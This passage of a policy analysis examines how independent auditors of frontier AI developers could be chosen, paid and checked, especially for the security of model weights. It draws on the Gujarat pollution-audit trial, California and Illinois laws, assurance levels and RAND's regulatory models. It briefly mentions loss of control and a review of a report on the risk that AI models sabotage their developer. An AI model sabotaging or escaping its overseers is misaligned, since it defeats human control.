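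### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order required yearly pollution audits of high-risk factories. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the state regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, and factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480), so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

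The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
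- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system, and near the end of the trial the researchers also back-checked a sample of them. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

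Under the new system that figure fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The change does not seem to be due to better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems reported more pollution at the factories under the new one.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. Accurate reports put those factories at the greatest risk, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or power to about one factory in ten.

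The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, for example, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with back-checks.

### Whether the result carries over to security audits

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. But some security findings are as easy to recheck as a pollution reading. If an auditor reports that 20 people can copy Larkfield's weights, a second team can arrive unannounced and count the accounts with that access. A central fund would also be cheap to run for so few companies. If each audit cost $2 million, a levy on five developers would have to raise $10 million a year.

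The Gujarat method could make auditors more truthful about whether controls are present, but its back-checks would be much less useful for judging whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. No instrument gives the right answer to that question, and two honest teams could disagree.

Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked at its factories. Far fewer firms could examine an AI training cluster, and some of those might already have helped a developer design its controls. Back-checks would let more outsiders see a developer's weak points, although government assessors with security clearances could carry them out.

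The improvement would probably be smaller as well, because some Gujarat auditors apparently skipped the measurements, and a large accounting firm is unlikely to start from such a low standard. The effect on developers' behaviour is harder to predict. Gujarat's factories cut pollution because the regulator could punish them for exceeding a limit, whereas Illinois sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could receive an accurate report of poor security and change nothing.

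### Seals and certificates

When certification is voluntary, the companies that most want a certificate may be the ones with the most to hide. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* found this pattern among websites that displayed a privacy seal from a company called TRUSTe. It compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of the certified ones untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the rest. Edelman (2006) pointed to the certifiers' incentives, since they earned money for each seal they issued and nothing for turning an applicant away.

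TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one had to change something first. Both sets of figures could be right. If 100 of every 1,000 applicants were untrustworthy, and TRUSTe turned away 120 applicants, including 52 of the untrustworthy ones, then 48 of the 880 sites with seals would be untrustworthy, or about 5.5 per cent.

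Edelman's study has limits as evidence about security audits. TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal information, which is not quite what SiteAdvisor measured, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A compulsory audit also removes self-selection, because all developers must have one, though the auditor still has an incentive to please the client.

In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of faking its customers' compliance with SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The group's account, DeepDelver's *Delve*, alleges that the company made up evidence of board meetings and tests, and wrote conclusions that audit firms then signed. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group says that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

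Delve denies the accusations. It attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, Inc. reports. Delve later called the criticism "a mix of fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*, and said it was removing some audit firms from its network.

Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud, since SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard text. It would be much more serious if someone other than the auditor had written the conclusions, but that allegation comes from anonymous critics. Even if Delve did nothing wrong, its business model creates a conflict of interest. A platform that prepares the evidence and steers hundreds of customers to an audit firm may matter more to that firm than any single customer does.

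Frontier developers are large enough to hire their own auditors, but they rely on certificates from smaller suppliers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on certificates may bear the liability if those certificates turn out to be flawed.

### What "independent" means to AI companies

In the White House accord, developers promise independent assessments, but the accord does not define independence. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, complains that it also does not specify who may carry them out or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that helped design the controls under review. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit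 to outside quality review.

Anthropic proposed in its June 2026 policy framework that an evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer and that the individuals involved should have no major conflicts of interest (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review stating any disagreements and whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish any concerns, including about how the developer had treated it.

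That is more freedom than the Illinois law gives an auditor, whose report reaches the public only after the developer has redacted it. But Anthropic's proposal has the developer "engage" the evaluator, so the company still chooses who evaluates it. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to letting outsiders evaluate its models will create meaningful oversight. For the security of model weights, that depends partly on what the evaluators may examine. In an essay published with the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside tests of four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. All four concern what a model can do rather than how easily someone could steal it.

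The chief executives of several developers have since promised to host "embedded" evaluators, who would have much the same access to internal systems and staff as employees do. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats the evaluators' terms of engagement and what they may disclose as unsettled. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that developers should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. It also proposes that developers admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which could partly serve as a back-check.

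An evaluator can meet all these conditions and still depend on the developer. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by state senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, the non-profit that tests AI models. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The free access is not evidence that METR softened its findings, but an evaluator that cannot afford such sums needs the developer's goodwill to do its job.

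*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar criticism of AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed independence standard. It argues that the standard overlooks evaluators' recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers, and that it cannot stop evaluators from worrying that the developer won't invite them back. Banning fees would not remove that worry, because access may be worth more than money to a non-profit evaluator.

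### Registers, licences and penalties

California has begun to regulate auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills, one of which, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. This is an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, as SB 53 requires, would probably count.

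AB 1405 closes two of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. An audit firm may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months, and auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. A firm also may not audit controls it designed. The firm's report must list anything in scope that the firm did not assess, and its staff may report misconduct to the state without retaliation.

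Legislators softened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the 2025 version barred auditors from joining a client for a year after the audit, to prevent collusion. The final text lets an auditor apply for a job with the client right after finishing the audit.

The other law, SB 813, lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" and requires it to publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. No company has to hire one of these organisations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets them accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. That rule would not help the partner in Larkfield's case, because this year's fee is safe whatever she writes and she is worried about the next five years.

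SB 813 requires the state to consider lapses in an organisation's own cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend it. This requirement is especially relevant to model weights. The audit clause that legislators dropped from SB 53 had no such safeguard.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator could strike auditors off, but mostly reviewed reports as a formality |
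| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Repeat readings, with pay linked to accuracy |
| FedRAMP, traditional process | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | FedRAMP's staff review the results |
| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | The auditor must disclose conflicts, but faces no penalty |
| California's AB 1405 | The company | The company | The state can remove an auditor from the register |

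Virginia may go further by licensing AI auditors. Its legislators told a state commission to recommend a licensing system, and Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027, according to its article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigned for the California laws, compares AI auditors to accounting firms and argues that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron.

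The same example shows the limits of reputation as a check on auditors. Andersen had a great deal to lose and approved Enron's accounts anyway. Enron's fraud came to light, but a theft of model weights might not, so an auditor who passed a badly protected developer could keep a good reputation for years.

Formal penalties also depend partly on someone discovering poor work, though a state could find it by re-examining a sample of audits. Unlike SB 1047, AB 1405 sets no civil penalties of its own for auditors. An auditor that commits a violation can lose its registration, after a chance to correct the problem, and be referred to the Attorney General. Complaints against licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board instead. Losing registration would be ruinous for a firm that only audits AI.

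The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed SB 813 as premature. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before it designates anyone to perform them, and repeated its preference for international standards. It also complained that the bill did not require auditors to have minimum experience, accreditation or proven methods, so a state designation could lend credibility to weak ones. The alliance's members include AI developers and the accounting firm EY, which sells audits.

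The complaint about qualifications is a good reason for stricter rules, which the state can still write into its criteria. The argument for waiting is weaker for frontier developers, because Illinois has already decided that they need auditors from 2028, and those auditors will start work whether or not an international standard is ready.

Better rules for auditors would not solve the problem of what they examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed schemes could miss the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit against Larkfield's framework would also be too narrow, because the framework openly included no plans for foreign spies. Even an auditor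 chosen at random and paid from a central fund would have to report that Larkfield had substantially complied.

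## Audit designs meant for frontier developers and state-level threats

Illinois's auditors will check whether developers keep their own promises. Researchers have proposed deeper audits and stricter standards, but most of this work has not been put into practice. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor could become more certain of what goes on inside an AI company, and Mitch and colleagues at RAND describe who could decide how secure the company has to be.

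### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. A level describes how sure the auditor is of her conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company. At each higher level, she gets more time and access and takes less on trust. The costs below are rough guesses, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and AIUC, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

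| Level | Length | Who audits | Estimated cost | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Typically a few weeks | One organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | Several accredited auditors, whose work an oversight body can inspect | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
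| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one AI system. She sends it test questions through the API, with its safety filters on and off, and reads the company's organisation chart, written statements and an overview of its safeguards. She takes these documents largely at face value. She might find that the system can write working attack software, or that internal documents contradict a published policy. She would miss anything the company deliberately hid, such as a second system.

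An AAL-2 auditor looks at the company as well as the system. She repeats a sample of the company's own tests, inspects some of its logs, reads records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews staff in several departments. She confirms that the model she is testing is the one customers use. These checks should expose carelessness, selective reporting of good results and basic security failures. She still assumes that her samples are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving her.

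AAL-3 auditors stay for years and may examine any system, process or decision, including the internals of every model. They can observe major decisions as the company makes them, and automated monitoring alerts them to important changes. They also track how the company uses its computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as capacity that is unaccounted for. Most attempts at concealment should fail, but a company could still deceive the auditors if it compromised the monitoring equipment or if several parties conspired.

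AAL-4 auditors assume the company is trying to cheat. Separate teams make unannounced inspections, take hardware apart to look for tampering, and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computers or theft. The idea comes from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think the US and China might need audits of this kind to verify an agreement on AI safety. They concede that a completely new method of cheating or a compromised chip supplier could defeat even these audits.

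They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

### What the levels mean for the security of weights

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk. One is information security, which includes sabotage and the theft of weights, research and customer data. They warn that an auditor may find a company's public API well protected while its training cluster and stored weights are exposed. The SOC 2 report of Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has this weakness. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the company as a whole. If the company hires penetration testers separately, the lead auditor should see the testers' findings and look for anything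 that neither examined.

The recommended minimum does not achieve this. An auditor who spends three weeks testing a model through its API learns almost nothing about who can copy the weights. An auditor at AAL-2 should notice basic security failures, but auditors don't directly verify every important part of a company's security procedures until AAL-3.

A more fundamental limit is that the levels mainly guard against a deceptive company rather than a skilled thief. An AAL-2 auditor samples Larkfield's access log, an AAL-3 auditor sees every entry as it arrives, and an AAL-4 auditor can be confident that Larkfield has not edited it, but the log would look clean to all three if a spy had taken over both approvers' accounts. Some AAL-4 measures, especially tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections, would also hinder a spy. But high assurance does not imply strong security, since an auditor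 could establish with near certainty that a developer had reached only SL2 on RAND's scale of weight protection. A high assurance level is useful against state-level theft only if someone also sets a demanding security standard for the company to meet.

### RAND's four models for setting and enforcing a standard

In the strictest of the four models that Mitch and colleagues sketch, an act of Congress would empower an institute within the Commerce Department to set security rules, inspect developers in person and punish violations. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to achieve an outcome, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering the weights, but could choose their own methods. Teams from the NSA or CISA could test whether they had succeeded.

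In RAND's illustration, the fine for a critical violation starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. The institute could also halt training or release of a model until the company fixed the problem. By comparison, Illinois can fine a developer at most $3 million per violation.

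This model covers every high-risk developer and sets the highest bar, but it costs the industry the most. RAND also warns that a government agency may lack the expertise to keep its rules current, and that companies that resent them may do only the minimum on the checklist. The threshold is another weakness, as in Illinois, because a capable but efficiently trained model could fall into the middle tier, which has yearly audits of basic controls but no government break-in tests.

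The second model works through federal purchasing. FedRAMP would gain an AI branch, and developers would have to pass an outside audit and get its approval before agencies could use their models. RAND notes that a developer can currently serve agencies through an approved cloud without applying the full set of controls to its own development systems. The required protection would rise with the sensitivity of the data, from SL1–SL3 for personnel records up to SL5 for secret intelligence. The government could start sooner because it would not need a new law. Companies that found the burden too heavy could stay out, but this is also the main drawback, since strict rules might drive developers away from government work.

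RAND proposed to base this model on the White House memorandum behind the software attestation form, but OMB has since rescinded that memorandum. RAND itself also considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, so agencies might at first have had no developer they could approve for their most secret work.

Under the third model, an industry consortium would write the standard, accredit outside auditors and publish a register of certified models. Companies know which safeguards are worth their cost, can update a standard quickly, and may take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. But no company would have to join, and a demanding standard would discourage membership. RAND's case studies also found that industry bodies for electricity and payment cards relied on powers authorised by government to enforce their rules, and the AI industry has no such powers.

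The fourth model leaves companies to regulate themselves, while the government offers standards, intelligence, security testing and help with vetting staff. It imposes no burden and would probably leave security uneven. Current federal policy is closest to this model. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September accord as a continuation of self-regulation, although the accord adds an outside auditor.

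RAND advises strict government rules if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe and lighter ones if the danger is more moderate, without choosing one of the four models. For theft by states, fewer of the models are realistic than this advice suggests, because the weaker ones depend on developers volunteering, and defence against an intelligence service is the most expensive thing to ask of them.

### What only governments can add

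An intelligence agency may know that a foreign state is targeting a particular company and how that state usually breaks in. If the agency shared this, the company could strengthen its defences against that method first. However, one industry expert told RAND that the government shares too many technical details that companies can find for themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to spend. To share more, agencies would have to give some of the company's staff security clearances or write declassified extracts. These extracts might be too vague for an auditor to know which control to examine.

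Governments can also investigate people more thoroughly than an employer can. RAND suggests full security clearances for some AI researchers, or a lighter check in which an agency searches its databases for ties to foreign intelligence and tells the company only whether the person passed. The US once had a similar scheme for chemical plants, and it identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But only US citizens can get a clearance, and AI companies rely heavily on researchers born abroad. The agency that handles clearances also already has a backlog. A search of government records would probably miss an engineer with a clean past who later decides to sell the model weights.

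The third contribution is testing defences with people who know how states attack. Some US government red teams plan their attacks using classified reports on the methods of countries such as China and Russia. They can also take longer than commercial teams. RAND found that commercial exercises typically last two to three months, while CISA's test of a federal agency lasted eight. The defence department also uses only its own staff to conduct its Level 3 assessments.

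Government testers presumably cannot bribe or threaten a company's staff either, and they may hold back their best undisclosed vulnerabilities, since using one would reveal it to the company. CISA lost red-team staff in early 2025, and the defence department's teams already have more requests than they can easily meet. RAND expects some developers to refuse to let testers in for fear of exposing trade secrets or inviting regulation. It suggests starting with "purple team" exercises, in which the testers and the company's defenders work together openly. These would build trust and teach the defenders a good deal, but could not show whether they would notice an unannounced intruder.

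### What government bodies do now

So far, the best-known government testing of frontier AI has been of the models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, examines models before their release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that these followed earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, and that the new agreements allow classified testing. The agreements also cover research on AI security, but as announced they do not provide for inspections of the developers' networks.

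In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore could not check whether the framework covered the theft of model weights.

The NSA has run an AI Security Center since 2023. According to Mitch and colleagues, it publishes security guidance and offers defence contractors threat intelligence and penetration tests. A frontier developer with defence contracts might qualify for a penetration test, but neither the NSA nor Britain's AI Security Institute appears to have published the results of such a test on a frontier developer's network.

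Work on a standard for SL5, the top of RAND's scale, has gone further. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains 43 controls and adapts NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that FedRAMP uses. They want frontier developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which companies have to plan years ahead. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes how more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security officials, are working together on a standard and technical roadmap for SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach that level.

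An auditor could use the draft today, but a developer that met it would have completed only the parts that take longest to arrange. If high-confidence AAL-4 audits become possible in late 2027, they will arrive before any developer has reached SL5.

### Whether auditors become targets

The main objection to deep audits is that they give attackers new ways to reach developers' secrets. An audit firm that had examined five developers would know the weak points of all five, and a foreign intelligence service might find the firm easier to break into than any of its clients. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) concludes that handing audits to an outside firm requires the widest sharing of sensitive material, and that this may not be feasible for frontier developers.

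The security risk an audit adds depends on what information the auditors take off-site. Auditors don't need a copy of the weights to check who has access to them. Suppose 400 people at a developer can copy the weights. Five auditors who only read logs on the developer's premises cannot, and they add little to the number of people a spy might try to recruit. But if they store their notes on the audit firm's server, they create a new target.

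Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors read the most sensitive material on site or on monitored devices that the company supplies. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read it on site. This protects the documents, but auditors could still disclose what they remember. Background checks reduce that risk, but they also shrink an already small pool of experts.

The on-site arrangement can also weaken independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the journalist Krywko put this problem to critics of Anthropic's plan to host outside evaluators among its staff. The law professor Lilian Edwards called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects auditors to make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. But he also argues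 that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is hard to arrange remotely. A company could rotate its auditors every year, but then more outsiders would know its weak points.

Another answer is to divide the secrets, so that one auditor studies the storage system and another the staff records. A spy who recruited either would learn only part of what the audit team knows. But a thief needs a complete route to the weights, and someone on the team has to see enough to notice one. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit. That person would then be the most valuable to recruit and the best candidate for a government clearance.

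Technology may eventually reduce what auditors need to see. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Larkfield might use one to prove that all 2,000 entries in its access log carry two approvals while keeping the names secret, but the proof would not cover accesses missing from the log. The method is still too slow to be practical for frontier models. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material hidden from the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

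Writing more than one report is a simpler answer to the objection to detailed reports. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a summary to the public. The company could write the summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to leave out. Illinois lets the developer decide what to leave out.

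Anthropic's proposal would let the company remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary findings, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact gives up too much, but some redaction is justified in security audits, since a list of unpatched servers would help a thief. Edwards raises a stronger objection. She expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question", and a company can describe almost any embarrassing security finding as sensitive, so someone outside the company needs to read the full text. Larkfield could safely publish which attackers its defences are meant to stop, how long the auditors stayed and which systems they did not examine.

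### The industry's preference for limited access

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body for frontier developers, holds that outside assessors can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. They can confirm the company's test results, try to break its safeguards with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. It says assessors should receive only the information they need, and only after showing that they can protect it.

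The last condition is sensible, and minimum access suits the work the Forum has in mind. If an expert is checking whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, both sides can list in advance what she needs. But an auditor looking for a forgotten copy of the weights cannot know in advance which systems she will need to open, so AAL-3 auditors may examine anything.

The Forum's guidance covers model assessments but not broader auditing. A developer could follow all of the guidance without letting any outsider examine how it protects its weights.

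### Auditors inside the company

Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit as a partial alternative that keeps most secrets inside the company. An internal audit team checks the company's own controls and reports directly to the board, so the managers it criticises cannot easily suppress its findings. Banks and listed companies have long had such teams. The EU's code for AI developers requires signatories to make someone responsible for telling the board whether the company is managing the gravest risks adequately, and an internal audit team could do this.

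The team could consist of employees, outside contractors or both. Employees know the systems and already work within the company's security, but people outside the company may doubt their independence. Contractors look more independent and can start quickly, but the company has to share secrets more widely. A company can also switch approaches later, as the British bank Monzo did when it began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

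Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists when needed and can withhold the most sensitive evidence from them. One precedent is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. This protected Anthropic's secrets, but Brundage and colleagues class the review as AAL-1, the level at which an auditor would miss intentional concealment.

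For the security of weights, the most useful part of Gomez and colleagues' proposal is system-level audits, which test whether access limits, monitoring and incident response work in practice. Audits of governance alone can mislead. The credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security incidents but left known flaws unpatched until hackers used them in 2017. High-risk areas normally get one internal audit a year. A quick review of a new problem takes six to eight weeks, so a team could examine Larkfield's third cloud region soon after it opened.

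The proposal rests on practice in other industries, and nobody has yet measured whether internal audit makes AI developers more secure. Internal audit also has limited independence. An engineer who moves into the audit team may check a control she designed, unless the company makes her wait before auditing her old work. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Larkfield's internal auditors could count the people able to copy its unreleased model without showing the training cluster to anyone new, but customers and state officials would depend on the company to tell them the number.
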